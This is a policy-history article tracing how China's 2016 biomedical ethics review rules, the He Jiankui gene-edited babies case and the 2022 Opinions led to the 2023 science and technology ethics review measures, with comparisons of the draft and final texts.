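# The origins of China's 2023 science and technology ethics review measures: the 2016 biomedical rules, the He Jiankui case and the 2022 Opinions

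## What ethics review did China require before 2018?

The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), or the 2023 Measures, require Chinese universities, institutes, hospitals and companies to submit ethically risky projects to a committee. They cover every field of research, including some work on artificial intelligence. Ten central bodies issued them together, and they took effect on 1 December 2023. Much of their review system comes from older rules for hospital medicine, so working out what was new in 2023 means starting with those rules.

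### Kinds of document

The legal force of a Chinese rule depends on who issued it and in what form. Statutes, passed by the National People's Congress (the national legislature) or its standing committee, rank highest. Administrative regulations issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, rank second, and the rules of individual ministries rank third. *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology* (Zhang, 2026) describes these three tiers. Normative documents (规范性文件) rank below them. These are the many notices, guidelines and principles that ministries send to the organisations they supervise. The health ministry's drafting note to its *Regulations on the Clinical Application of New Biomedical Technologies* uses the same order, with normative documents last.

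The 2016 Measures on biomedical research are a ministry rule. The health ministry's official *Gazette* (2016) prints them as Order No. 11, which the minister, Li Bin, signed on 12 October 2016. The 2023 Measures were issued under a notice, and the science ministry's website lists them among its normative documents. Zhang puts ministry rules and normative documents under one label, but the form in which a document is issued is a better guide to its status. The difference in status shows in the penalties, since the 2016 order sets a fine of its own, while the 2023 Measures leave punishment to other laws and regulations.

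Joint "opinions" (意见) from the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council fall outside this hierarchy because they are not legislation, whatever their political weight. They set goals for officials, and ministries then write rules to match. Gu, You and Zheng (2023), three lawyers at the Beijing firm Han Kun, accordingly treat the 2022 Opinions as national policy guidance and planning in *A Brief Comment on the Draft Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review*.

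Before 2018, China's ethics review requirements came from rules ranking below statutes. According to Zhang, the first statutory provisions on ethics review, covering medical research and trials of drugs and devices, date to 2019.

### Review grows up field by field

Before a study begins, an ethics committee whose members have no stake in it reviews the plan. The members consider whether the risks to participants are worth taking and whether participants will understand what they are agreeing to. They can approve the plan, reject it or ask for changes. *Knowledge and attitudes of Chinese medical postgraduates toward research ethics* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the main purpose of these committees as independent review of proposals against ethical standards. In China, the committee usually sits inside the institution that does the research, which is practical but can weaken the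 committee's independence.

Each ministry developed rules for its own field at its own pace. The State Council approved regulations on laboratory animals in 1988. Even in their amended form, the State Council's *Regulations on the Administration of Laboratory Animals* (2017) only require staff to care for the animals and not to tease or abuse them, and they don't require an ethics committee. Under the science ministry's *Guiding Opinions on the Humane Treatment of Laboratory Animals* (2006), breeders and users of animals should have a committee, which they could call a management committee or an ethics committee, to check, among other things, that experiments are sensibly designed.

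Embryo research came under review in December 2003, when the science and health ministries issued their *Ethical Guiding Principles for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*. Article 3 applied the principles to everyone doing such research in China, whatever their type of institution, and Article 4 banned all research on reproductive cloning. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) reports that the principles also set a fourteen-day limit on embryo research and required institutions in the field to have ethics committees. Breaching the principles carried no specific charge or sentence.

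Ethics review was most developed for drug trials. Liu and colleagues trace China's first research ethics committees to this field, where the drug agency's 2003 rules required research institutions to set up independent committees. The agency's 2010 *Guiding Principles for Ethics Review of Drug Clinical Trials* required each committee to have at least five members, including a lawyer, someone from outside medicine and someone from outside the institution. Committees had to decide by a majority of members present and review each trial again at least once a year until it ended. For biotechnology, the science ministry's 2017 rules instead sorted research into three classes by risk and, as Zhang recounts, put human gene editing in the highest. Zou and colleagues class these as biosafety rules, separate from the rules on ethics review.

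### The 2007 trial rules and the 2016 Measures

In 1998, the health ministry issued a guide to ethics review for medicine as a whole, which Xiao mentions in *Ethics Deficient Principle of Ethical Instruction*. Proper rules followed nine years later with the Ministry of Health's *Measures for the Ethical Review of Biomedical Research Involving Humans (Trial)* (涉及人的生物医学研究伦理审查办法（试行）, 2007). The trial lasted almost a decade, until the National Health and Family Planning Commission (the health ministry's name from 2013 to 2018) issued its *Measures for the Ethical Review of Biomedical Research Involving Humans* (涉及人的生物医学研究伦理审查办法, 2016). These rules, the "2016 Measures", took effect on 1 December 2016.

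| | 2007 trial rules | 2016 Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a committee | Institutions doing biomedical research on humans, "including" medical and health institutions, research institutes, and disease-control and maternal and child health bodies | Medical and health institutions |
| Smallest committee | Five members | Seven members |
| Votes for a decision | Two thirds of the members | At least half of all members |
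| Filing the committee with the authorities | No such duty | Within three months, plus a yearly report |
| Sanctions | Unspecified punishment, public criticism, loss of eligibility for awards, a halt to the project | Correction orders, criticism, warnings, discipline, one fine |

The 2016 Measures lowered the share of committee members who had to agree from two thirds, under the 2007 rules, to half. The smallest committee allowed still needed four votes, because the minimum size rose from five members to seven. Larger committees needed fewer votes than before. With fifteen members, for example, the number fell from ten to eight. The 2016 Measures also call for members to meet and discuss a project until they agree, which the 2007 rules did not.

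The 2016 Measures covered more kinds of research than the 2007 rules, but fewer kinds of institutions. The ministry added psychology, traditional Chinese medicine, and studies that only collect people's samples, medical records or data on their behaviour. It also dropped an exemption for treatments that had been in clinical use for more than two years before the 2007 rules. Research institutes, however, were removed from the text. Articles 2 and 7 mention only medical and health institutions, although Zou and colleagues describe the Measures as also covering "relevant research institutions". Research institutes were probably left out because a committee had to file with the authority that registers its institution for medical practice, and a university laboratory has no such registration.

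Zhang links the revision to a 2015 experiment in which Chinese scientists used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos for the first time. The experiment may explain the revision's timing, but the revised text mentions neither genes nor embryos.

### One project, step by step

Before a hospital team could apply to try a new rehabilitation method on stroke patients and keep samples of their blood, the 2016 rules required the hospital to have an ethics committee. The committee needed at least seven members, including both men and women, drawn from biomedicine, from fields such as ethics, law and sociology, and from outside the hospital (Article 9). Within three months of creating the committee, the hospital had to file it with the registering authority, submit the members' CVs, the charter and the working procedures, and enter it in a national information system for medical research (Article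 14). The hospital also had to report to the authority on the committee's work by 31 March every year.

The team leader then applied (Article 19). Besides the form, the file had to contain:

- details of the leader, the legal credentials of the institutions involved and the source of the money;
- the research plan, with a literature review and any preclinical or animal data;
- the consent form for patients.

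Article 20 listed twelve points for the committee to examine, plus a catch-all. Most concerned the patients, such as whether the risk was reasonable against the expected benefit, whether the consent form was complete and easy to follow, whether patients knew they could leave at any time without giving a reason, and who would treat and compensate them if something went wrong. Other points dealt with the researchers' qualifications and conflicts of interest. One point had no counterpart in the 2007 list. It asked the committee to consider whether the study carried a risk of adverse public opinion (社会舆论风险). This is an odd task for a committee meant to protect patients, and it arguably protects the hospital and the authorities more.

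The committee then met to decide on the study (Article 23). It could approve the study, approve it after changes, ask to review a revised plan, or reject it, and it had to give reasons. It could also suspend or end a study. If the risk was no more than minimal, the team could ask for a shorter procedure, in which the chair or one or more members picked by the chair did the review (Article 24).

After approval, the project leader had to enter the project's main contents and the committee's decision in the national system before starting work (Article 25). At least two committee members then had to follow the study (Article 27). They checked whether the team was keeping to the plan or had changed it without permission, whether patients had suffered serious adverse events, and whether the study should stop.

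If the project was unusually risky or out of the ordinary, the committee could ask the province's committee of medical ethics experts for advice, but it did not have to (Article 28). The 2016 Measures therefore did not require any outside body to approve even the riskiest study before it began. Article 32 protected the independence of a hospital's committee by forbidding anyone to interfere in a review, but Article 16 placed the committee under the hospital's management and Article 42 let the hospital change its members.

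According to Shenzhen's official explanation of its local standard for ethics review, the 2016 Measures put review on a firmer legal footing, but institutions interpreted the clauses differently and followed different procedures. The city's health commission began writing its own standard in July 2018. Knowledge of ethics review was also uneven among the 514 medical postgraduates in south-central China whom Liu and colleagues surveyed in 2021. Of these, 62.6% knew of the health ministry's review rules, but only 36.8% said they fully understood what ethics committees do. The researchers had recruited them through a compulsory medical ethics course, so the figures for young researchers in general may well have been lower.

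### Penalties

The 2016 Measures allowed fines only for hospitals that did research on people without an ethics committee. The local health authority first ordered the hospital to correct the violation by a deadline. If the hospital didn't comply, the authority issued a warning and could add a fine of at most 30,000 yuan, a little over 4,000 US dollars at the time (Article 45). The head of the hospital and others responsible also faced disciplinary action. If a hospital had a committee that broke the rules, for instance by having unqualified members or leaking patients' information, the hospital faced correction orders, criticism in an official circular or a warning, and those responsible faced disciplinary action (Article 46).

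A researcher who started without approval faced lighter penalties. Article 47 provided for an order to correct the breach, then criticism or a warning depending on its seriousness, and disciplinary action, but no fine. It also covered researchers who broke the consent rules or failed to report a serious adverse event promptly. Conduct that also broke the law on doctors or the regulations on medical institutions fell under those texts (Article 48). Anyone who caused injury or loss was liable in civil law, and was criminally liable only if the conduct was already a crime under another law (Article 49). As a ministry rule, the Measures could not create criminal offences.

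The 2007 rules were vaguer than the 2016 rules but in one respect harsher. They let the authorities halt a project and make the researcher ineligible for awards, and neither sanction appears in the 2016 chapter on liability. Zou and colleagues complain more generally that punishment often stopped at criticism or a warning because so many of the rules ranked below statute. Those were the sanctions in force when He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018.

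### Who and what the 2016 Measures left out

The 2016 Measures did not cover a psychology department testing students in its own laboratory, or a company trying out a device on volunteers at its own premises. If either worked with a hospital, the hospital's committee had to review the hospital's part, and foreign partners also had to apply to that committee (Article 30). Without a hospital, only rules for single fields could apply, such as the stem-cell principles, and most research on people fell under none of them. The health ministry and three other bodies closed this gap for universities and research institutes in February 2023 with the life-science Measures (2023).

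The 2016 Measures applied only to biomedical research. Their definition covered research on the human body, its illnesses and their treatment, and on data about people that a medical institution collected for science. Engineers did not need an ethics committee's approval under the Measures to build a face-recognition system, nor did a company need it to test how a news feed changed the mood of millions of users.

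## What did the He Jiankui case expose, and why was a national ethics committee created?

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited with CRISPR when they were embryos. He Jiankui had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The fathers in the trial carried HIV and the mothers did not, and the stated aim was to produce children immune to the virus. The medical case was weak. As Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021) point out in *Making sense of it all*, washing the father's sperm before fertilisation already prevents infection, and the team did that too. Neither twin had the CCR5 deletion the team wanted.

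### A forged approval and a late registration

The 2016 Measures bound any hospital that took part in the research, but not universities. He Jiankui had a form that appeared to show approval from the ethics committee of Shenzhen HarMoniCare Women and Children's Hospital. The hospital said that its committee had never met to discuss the project and that it suspected the signatures were forged. Shenzhen's medical ethics committee then found that HarMoniCare had not registered its ethics committee with the city's health authorities, as the South China Morning Post reported in *Chinese city where 'Frankenstein' scientist He Jiankui produced gene-edited twins reviews rules* (2018). The registration requirement works only if someone checks for hospitals that have not complied.

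Guangdong province investigated the case, and the state news agency Xinhua published the preliminary findings in January 2019. As Chen and colleagues quote them, He Jiankui put together a team in June 2016 and recruited eight couples between March 2017 and November 2018 with forged ethics review documents. Chinese rules bar people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so the team sent healthy people to take the blood tests in their place.

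Some people in the field still described the approval as genuine. In *Research ethics*, a panel discussion that Jia (2020) co-chaired and wrote up, Jia said that the hospital's committee had approved the work and apparently lacked the necessary knowledge of genome editing. A committee that doesn't understand a project needs training or a more expert body above it, whereas catching a forged approval requires someone to check with the hospital. The court later found forgery, so that problem is better documented than the committee's lack of knowledge.

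A working committee would also have had to read the consent form. According to Chen and colleagues, the form called the project "AIDS vaccine research" and did not address how edits in the wrong place might affect a child.

China's clinical trial register, an outside check on the project, raised objections only twenty months after the trial's stated start. The register requires researchers to register before they recruit the first participant, but *Researcher Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment* (2018), from the Chinese business magazine Caixin, reports that He Jiankui applied only weeks before the news broke. The application dated the trial from 7 March 2017 to 7 March 2019. It listed the university and HarMoniCare as organisers and the university as the source of funds or materials, but both denied any knowledge of the trial. On 8 November 2018 the register told the applicants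 that the trial did not meet its requirements, and by 28 November they had still not answered its questions about ethics review, consent, design and funding. Chen and colleagues, relying on He Jiankui's own documents, give 8 November as the day of registration, but Caixin's account is more detailed and fits the unanswered questions better.

### The judgment of 30 December 2019

The Nanshan District People's Court in Shenzhen heard the case in private, and He Jiankui pleaded guilty. By then a second pregnancy had led to a third gene-edited baby. The court convicted three people of illegal medical practice, with the following sentences, which China Daily reported in *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019):

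- He Jiankui: three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about 430,000 US dollars);
- Zhang Renli, from a medical institution in Guangdong: two years in prison and a fine of 1 million yuan;
- Qin Jinzhou, from another Guangdong medical institution: eighteen months, suspended for two years, and a fine of 500,000 yuan.

The court convicted the three defendants of practising medicine without a licence, an offence under Article 336 of the Criminal Law. None of them was a licensed doctor. The court mentioned the forged review documents and the breach of medical ethics, but the conviction did not rest on the ethics rules. A licensed doctor who had done the same things might well have escaped this charge.

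The ethics rules alone would have brought very little punishment. The only fine in the 2016 Measures was for hospitals, and its maximum was a hundredth of He Jiankui's fine. The health and science authorities had stronger administrative powers outside the Measures, and they banned those involved for life from working in assisted reproduction and from applying for research funding, as Zhang Yangfei (2019) reported in *Man sentenced for illegal medical practice*.

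Liu (2020), a legal scholar at Henan University, notes in *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* that China's guideline on assisted reproduction already forbade changing the genes of human embryos for reproduction. However, the guideline carried no serious penalty. Liu thought the court's sentence was too light, since Chinese law treats offences that carry three years or less as minor, while similar conduct could bring up to ten years in the United Kingdom and twenty in France. Liu wanted a specific crime with a heavier penalty.

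### Explanations of what failed

The provincial investigators mostly blamed He Jiankui. They said he organised and paid for the experiments himself, in pursuit of fame, and deceived everyone whose job was to supervise him. Much of this is true, but it also suited the authorities. Chen and colleagues object that this account ignores the responsibilities of the university and the government. State television had celebrated He's gene-sequencing machine in 2017, and the central government had picked him for its Thousand Talents Plan, a recruitment programme for leading scientists. The website of the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, hailed the twins as a historic breakthrough, then deleted the article when the condemnation began.

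Outsiders could not check the official account either. In *Chinese bioethicists call for 'reboot' of biomedical regulation* (Cohen, 2019), the bioethicist Qiu Renzong said that nobody had disclosed who the investigators were, what procedures they followed or what they found. Qiu did not believe that the government as such was involved, but he could not rule out that some officials were.

The sociologist Joy Zhang and the bioethicist Ruipeng Lei looked at the system around him. In *Is Chinese Bioethics Ready to Move Forward from the CRISPR Baby Scandal?* (2023), an essay for the Hastings Center, they count four institutions that He Jiankui got past and identify three gaps that made this possible:

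- **Commercial ties.** The state pushed academics towards industry without building ethical oversight to match. He Jiankui owned six companies and had a large stake in seven, by Chen and colleagues' count, and did not tell the couples about these interests.
- **Fragmented oversight.** Institutions often had little idea what other institutions were doing.
- **Uneven local capacity.** Some places knew far less than others about research ethics. Zhang and Lei describe the consent form as closer to a business contract, written to protect the researchers.

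A 2018 survey of 324 institutions by the China Association for Science and Technology, the national federation of scientific societies, found that ethics bodies were unevenly spread. Zhang Zhihao (2019) reports in *Ethics reviews need upgrade, experts say* that 87.5% of medical institutions had one, but only 17.6% of universities, 5.4% of research institutes and 1% of companies. One would expect roughly this pattern from rules that applied only to hospitals.

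The most forceful Chinese criticism came in May 2019, when Lei, Zhai Xiaomei, Zhu Wei and Qiu published a comment in *Nature* calling on China to "reboot" its ethics governance. They argued that hiring, funding and peer review in Chinese science rewarded people too much for being first. They wanted severe penalties. They also wanted the State Council to govern research in place of a collection of ministries, whose oversight they called "fragmented and hampered by staff incompetence or resistance" (quoted in Cohen). Zou and colleagues group the comment's proposals under six headings: regulation, registration, monitoring, information, education and the prevention of discrimination.

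That summer, three of the four bioethicists, Zhai, Lei and Qiu (2019), added in *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident* that He Jiankui claimed to have done a great many animal experiments but never published them. If he had, they argue, colleagues would have known to watch where the work was going. They slightly overstate the gap in the earlier rules when they say these specified no penalties, since the 2016 Measures had some, but they are right that the rules were a very weak deterrent.

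### What a better committee rule could have fixed

Li Zhenzhen, who studies science ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, proposed several tiers of review, from the institution up to the national level, with the riskiest experiments going to the top. Li told Zhang Zhihao that He Jiankui's experiment would not have happened under such a system, because national approval would have been nearly impossible to get. Zhai, Lei and Qiu likewise wanted provincial and national committees, as well as the institution's own, to review projects in emerging biotechnology.

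Li's claim seems too strong, because a researcher who forges a hospital's approval can also skip applying to a national body. Tiered review could still have helped indirectly, but only if clinics checked approvals. If every fertility clinic had known that editing an embryo for reproduction needed national approval, a form from one local hospital would no longer have looked sufficient, and a clinic could have checked a short national list more easily than the files of hundreds of hospitals.

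Tiered review helps more when applicants are honest but their local committee lacks the expertise to judge the research. Zhai made this argument in Jia's panel. She said that China had left approval entirely to institutions' own committees, which varied widely in ability, and would now send medium- and high-risk research to a higher level. But Huang Yu, a geneticist at Peking University, warned that review is slow and expensive and that research teams usually bear the cost.

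Extending the duty to universities would have made the Southern University of Science and Technology responsible for reviewing its own staff's projects. That is an improvement, but a committee cannot review a project that nobody submits. Better filing rules have a similar weakness because, as Joy Zhang and Lei stress, recording a project in a database (备案) does not mean that anyone examines it. A committee can ask about conflicts of interest arising from commercial ties, but it has no control over hiring or funding policies that reward being first.

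### New laws in 2020 and 2021

The legislature's clearest response to the case is in the Civil Code. The section on personality rights had its first reading in August 2018, before the case became public. The clause on human genes and embryos appeared only at the second reading in April 2019, according to the timeline in Zhang Zhihao's *Civil code will strengthen research ethics* (2020). The legislature adopted the Code in May 2020. Under Article 1009, medical and scientific work on human genes and embryos must follow the law and state rules, and must not endanger health, offend against ethics or harm the public interest. Peng, Lv and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China*, read this as making researchers who breach the article liable in civil law.

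The Biosecurity Law followed in October 2020. Its Article 34 requires biotechnology research to conform to ethical principles. Article 40 requires clinical research on new biomedical technologies to pass ethics review and take place in a qualified medical institution.

Amendment XI to the Criminal Law, in force from 1 March 2021, created the crime that Liu had called for. The new Article 336-1 makes it an offence to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. Conviction no longer depends on whether the person has a medical licence. Serious cases carry up to three years in prison, the same term He Jiankui received, and especially serious ones carry three to seven.

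The December 2021 revision of the Science and Technology Progress Law went well beyond medicine. Article 103 provides for a national ethics committee and makes research institutes, universities and companies responsible for reviewing their own scientific work. Article 107 prohibits research that violates science and technology ethics. Those who seriously break the rules for scientific work are listed in a database of serious misconduct. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?*, an article on Chinese embryo research law, also describes this sanction. The revision matters more for the 2023 Measures than the other three laws do, because the first article of the Measures cites it as a legal basis.

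### The National Ethics Committee

The national committee already existed when the revised law mentioned one. On 24 July 2019 the Party's central commission for deepening reform, chaired by Xi Jinping, approved a plan to set it up. Xinhua's *Xi presides over 9th meeting of central committee for deepening overall reform* (2019) lists the plan first among the eleven documents approved at the meeting. The committee was meant to promote a comprehensive, orderly and coordinated system for governing science and technology ethics, with more detailed rules. The government released few details at first. Duan Weiwen, a philosopher of technology at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said in Jia's panel that officials were still discussing the committee's exact function and jurisdiction.

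Sources disagree on when the committee began because it was set up in stages. The July date is when the plan was approved, and it is the only date based on an official report of the event itself. After that approval, Duan said the committee would launch soon and its membership was nearly complete. Peng and colleagues date the committee to October 2019, which is probably when the formal decision to establish it was made. Caixin's *In Depth* (2023) describes a joint announcement by top Party and state bodies less than a year after the scandal. Joy Zhang and Lei give 2020, as does Enkai Zhang's 2026 review of biotechnology rules, but that is more likely to be when the committee started work.

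The committee has three subcommittees, for life sciences, medicine and artificial intelligence. *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions*, a paper on unethical research that foreign scientists move to China, criticises this structure because each subcommittee has to cover an enormous range of research. It recommends smaller working groups for particular technologies.

The government has published little about the committee's members or meetings, but other documents mention its work. The notice that issued the life-science Measures in February 2023 records that the committee examined and passed them, and that the State Council then gave its consent.

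A month later, the leadership reorganised science policy and created the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body. The reorganisation plan made the National Ethics Committee an academic and professional expert committee under the new commission's leadership, and ended its status as a coordinating body of the State Council. The *Nature* comment had called for the State Council to take charge of research governance, but the 2023 reorganisation put a Party body in charge. The notice for the 2023 Measures reflects this change. It records the commission's consent and does not mention the National Ethics Committee, though the committee may still have advised on the text.

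### Did the case cause the committee's creation?

The timing suggests that the He case was at least part of the reason for the national ethics committee, since the plan for it was approved only eight months after the twins were announced. Duan said that after the scandal the ethics committee of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the China Association for Science and Technology both appealed for a top-level expert group on research ethics. Premier Li Keqiang responded to the case in December 2018 by calling for more integrity in research. The article on the fourteen-day rule says that the forged forms made the government realise that its review system was inadequate. This is plausible, but it is an interpretation, not a record of what officials thought.

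However, the idea of a national committee was older than the case. Zhai said in *Ethics body set to improve oversight of tech* (Wang, 2019) that there had "long been calls" for a top-level committee to unify supervision. In February 2019, she had said that scientists had been debating multi-tier review for some time without agreeing. The health ministry had also had its own expert committee on medical ethics since 2000. According to Zou and colleagues, it made policy and organised training, while hospitals did the reviews. But China had no ethics committee above the ministries. Zhai complained that different departments had different standards, which left loopholes, and she mentioned artificial intelligence and brain science as well as gene editing. Xinhua's report of the July meeting does not mention He Jiankui.

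Some of the ethics reforms that followed the scandal had begun before it. Shenzhen's health commission started writing its local review standard in July 2018, four months before the public learned of the twins, although the South China Morning Post reported that December that city officials were considering such guidelines in the scandal's wake. The plan for a national committee probably also predated the scandal. The scandal best explains why that plan reached Xi's commission in 2019, after years of debate without agreement. The committee's broad remit, which includes artificial intelligence, owes more to the older complaint about divided ministries and to worries about other new technologies.

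## What do the 2022 Opinions require, and what force do they have?

By the end of 2021, China had a national ethics committee and a law that made institutions review their own research, but no general plan for how ministries, provinces and institutions should divide the work. The Opinions supplied one. The science ministry released a draft on 28 July 2021, Xi Jinping's reform commission approved the text on 17 December, and Xinhua published the final version on 20 March 2022. A department of the science ministry drafted the Opinions, and the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued them, although the Hastings Center credits the National Ethics Committee with drafting and publishing them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated both versions, as *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance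 of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025) and *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025).

### The problem, the approach and the principles

The Opinions begin with an admission that was not in the draft. They say that Chinese science is growing fast and raising more ethical problems, while the institutions that govern it are imperfect, the rules are incomplete and some fields are well behind others. The last point is fair, since most hospitals had ethics committees and almost no companies did.

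The Opinions set five requirements for how officials should govern science and technology ethics. "Ethics first" means preventing problems throughout a project instead of stepping in after harm occurs. "Compliance with law" means governing through laws and rules, and writing the missing ones faster. "Agile governance" means watching for new risks and changing the rules quickly in response. The system must also suit "national conditions", meaning China's stage of scientific development, its society and its culture. "Open cooperation" means exchanges with other countries and Chinese participation in global ethics governance. The Opinions don't rank these requirements, although they can conflict. For example, governing through law can make it harder to respond quickly, because the legislature takes much longer to change a statute than a ministry takes to change a notice.

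Five principles apply to the research itself:

- Human wellbeing: research should benefit the economy, society, people's livelihoods and the environment.
- The right to life: researchers should avoid harm to body and mind as far as possible, respect dignity and privacy, and let participants know what is going on and choose whether to take part. They should use fewer laboratory animals, replace them where possible and treat them better.
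- Fairness: researchers should respect religious and cultural differences and avoid discrimination.
- Risk control: they should assess uncertainty honestly and prevent misuse of results.
- Openness: they should encourage the public to take part, disclose work that raises major ethical issues and report on it truthfully.

The first principle is so broad that He Jiankui could have cited it to justify his work. Only the second is nearly specific enough for a committee to check on a form.

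### Who does what

The National Ethics Committee guides and coordinates the system, and the science ministry handles the daily work of its secretariat. The committee's member bodies write ethical norms, oversee review and organise education, each within its own remit. Provinces and the ministries in charge of particular industries supervise the institutions under them and report regularly to the committee. Responsibility therefore remained divided between ministries, a division bioethicists had complained about in 2019, but with the committee added to coordinate them.

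The main duty falls on the university, institute, hospital or company that does the research. This is practical because the institution employs the researchers, controls the laboratory and can see a project before it starts, whereas no ministry could read every research plan in China. But the institution also wants the results. To address this conflict, the Opinions require it to give its ethics committee the conditions to work independently, and they send cases against an institution or its head to the department above it. A private company doesn't have a department above it in the way a public university does, so that safeguard probably works better in the public sector.

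The Chinese text requires an ethics review committee only at institutions that work in fields such as life sciences, medicine and artificial intelligence and whose research touches ethically sensitive areas. CSET's translation joins the two conditions with "or", which would oblige every AI company to set up a committee, but the Chinese reads more naturally as requiring both. The 2023 Measures repeat the sentence, and Jiang (2023), in *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review*, translates it with an "if". On this reading, a company whose software forecasts warehouse stock needs no committee, while one whose software diagnoses depression probably does. The second case is uncertain because the Opinions never define a sensitive area.

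### From risk assessment to expert re-review

Suppose a Chinese company and a foreign university want to test an AI-controlled brain implant on volunteers. Under the 2022 Opinions, the project needs an ethical risk assessment or review, as does every science and technology activity. Because it involves people, an ethics committee must also approve it. Work on laboratory animals needs the same approval. If the company can't set up its own committee, it must ask another institution's committee to do the review. The project leader must then stay within what the committee approved.

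The National Ethics Committee must draw up a list of high-risk activities. If the implant is on it, the company must register the project, keep reassessing its risks and be ready to deal with incidents. Outside experts then re-review the ethics committee's decision, under a mechanism that provinces and ministries must set up. In *New Guideline Will Enhance Oversight of Research in Frontier Fields* (2022), a China Daily article that the Chinese Academy of Sciences reposted, Dai Guoqing, who headed the science ministry's supervision department, described several rounds of review by local regulators, but the Opinions mention only the expert re-review.

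A project with a foreign partner must also follow the ethics rules of both countries and pass review in both. The Opinions explicitly require expert re-review if the project is high-risk. Zeng Yi, who directs an AI ethics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called this "a big deal" in the same article, because foreign researchers could no longer do in China what their home countries judged too risky. That holds if the home country reviews such research, but the rule adds little if it doesn't.

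Public funders must monitor the ethics of the projects they pay for at every stage, from the call for proposals to the final assessment. The Opinions also call for a fast review procedure for emergencies such as epidemics. The wording is less firm on two other measures. Officials are to "explore" regional review centres, and institutions are to start accepting each other's reviews "gradually". The Opinions set no deadline for either.

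### Sanctions

An institution investigates its own staff first. The Chinese text reserves strict accountability for serious cases, but CSET's translation omits this qualification. The regulator, the funder or the employer can then order the person responsible to correct the breach, stop the work, take back grants and awards, cancel professional qualifications, and bar them from publicly funded research for a set period. The Opinions do not provide for fines. Party members also face Party discipline, public servants face official discipline, and suspected crimes go to the criminal courts.

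The heaviest measure bans offenders only from publicly funded research, so the China Daily article overstates it by describing a ban on future studies. The ban would have little effect on someone who pays for the experiments himself, as investigators said He Jiankui did, although an order to stop the work would still apply.

### What changed after the 2021 draft

CSET says that the final text closely resembles the draft. This is true of its structure and most of its wording, but several edits changed who has to do what.

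| | July 2021 draft | March 2022 text |
|---|---|---|
| Committee approval | Work with high ethical risks to humans or laboratory animals | All work involving humans or laboratory animals |
| List of high-risk activities | To be studied; no body named | A task of the National Ethics Committee |
| Registration | Explore a public register of committees and of projects with major risks | High-risk projects must register; public access not mentioned |
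| Expert re-review | None | For high-risk projects |
| Foreign collaboration | Stronger review, without details | Rules and review of every partner's country |
| National Ethics Committee | "Highest" body for advice, review, regulation and coordination | Guides and coordinates |
| Bans on individuals | Temporary or permanent, from public funding or from the field of work | Temporary, from publicly funded work |
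| Public participation | Establish mechanisms | Encourage |
| Ethics teaching in relevant degrees | Compulsory | "Important" |
| Plans for legislation | Research in key areas | Research in 2021–2025 on life sciences, medicine and artificial intelligence |

The wider approval rule matters most. Under the draft, a project would have needed committee approval only if someone, often the researcher, had first judged it high-risk. The final rule removes this step. It also avoids a retreat from the 2016 Measures, which already required the hospital's committee to review biomedical research on people regardless of risk. The drawback is that committees must also spend time on harmless surveys.

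Registration and expert re-review both depend on knowing which projects are high-risk. Giving a named body responsibility for the list of such projects made these duties workable, because without a list each institution could decide that its own projects were not high-risk.

The final text gives the committee less power than the draft, which would have made it a reviewer and regulator as well as an adviser. Supervision stays with provinces and ministries. Ministries may have wanted to keep their powers, though this is a guess. The committee still has some authority over the ministries, which must report to it and accept its supervision.

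The final text was milder than the draft because it removed lifetime bans and limited bans to public money. Permanent exclusion from a field of work was a very heavy sanction for a policy document, and the authorities had already imposed lifetime bans in the He case by other means. The drafters also dropped a clause that would have stopped anyone from judging ethics committees by certificates from bodies the Chinese government had not approved. They replaced it with an instruction for officials to explore a certification system.

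The final version adds "compliance with law" and a commitment to strengthen the Party's "centralized and unified leadership" of science. The Party clause concerns who directs the ministries and gives ethics committees no new test to apply to projects. The plan for legislation commits only to research on legislation, but it includes artificial intelligence alongside medicine as a field whose ethical norms might become law.

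Two points added to the Opinions after the July draft came from Xi's commission. According to the official Chinese report of its December meeting, the commission wanted high-quality innovation to go together with a high level of security, and warned against treating too many things as ethics problems (泛化). In the final text, the warning has become an instruction to the news media.

### Did the new title lower the document's rank?

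The draft was called "Guiding Opinions" (指导意见) and the final text just "Opinions" (意见). In notes to both translations, CSET says the issuers "downgraded it in authoritativeness" by dropping "Guiding", but this is probably wrong.

A department of the science ministry published the draft of the Opinions, and the offices that serve the country's top leaders issued the final text. The document's status rose less than this change suggests. The draft already gave instructions to Party committees at every level, which a science ministry cannot do on its own authority, so the ministry was probably writing for higher issuers from the start.

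The December meeting is better evidence. Xi's commission approved the ethics text while it was still called "Guiding Opinions". It also approved a plan for a unified national market, the subject that led the official report, under the plain title "Opinions", so the plain title can hardly have been a mark of low rank. The official English versions don't distinguish the two titles either. Xinhua's *Xi stresses building unified national market, enhancing government oversight* (2021) calls all the documents approved that day guidelines, and its *China releases guidelines to strengthen governance over ethics in science, technology* (2022) uses the same word for the final ethics text. China Justice Observer's *China regulates norms of science and technology* still calls the final version a "guiding document".

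Chinese legal scholars approach the status of such texts differently. In *On the Judicial Application of Documents Jointly Formulated by Party and Government Organs*, Fan Ying (2024) classifies joint documents by what they regulate and how. Some give broad guidance, while others manage internal affairs. The ethics Opinions, under either title, fit mostly in the first group.

### Binding on officials, but no basis for a fine

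The two general offices issued the Opinions with a notice in which they instructed all regions and departments to implement them conscientiously, according to their own conditions. For ministry and provincial officials, this is an order from above. A private company is outside this chain of command, and the state needs a legal basis to punish it.

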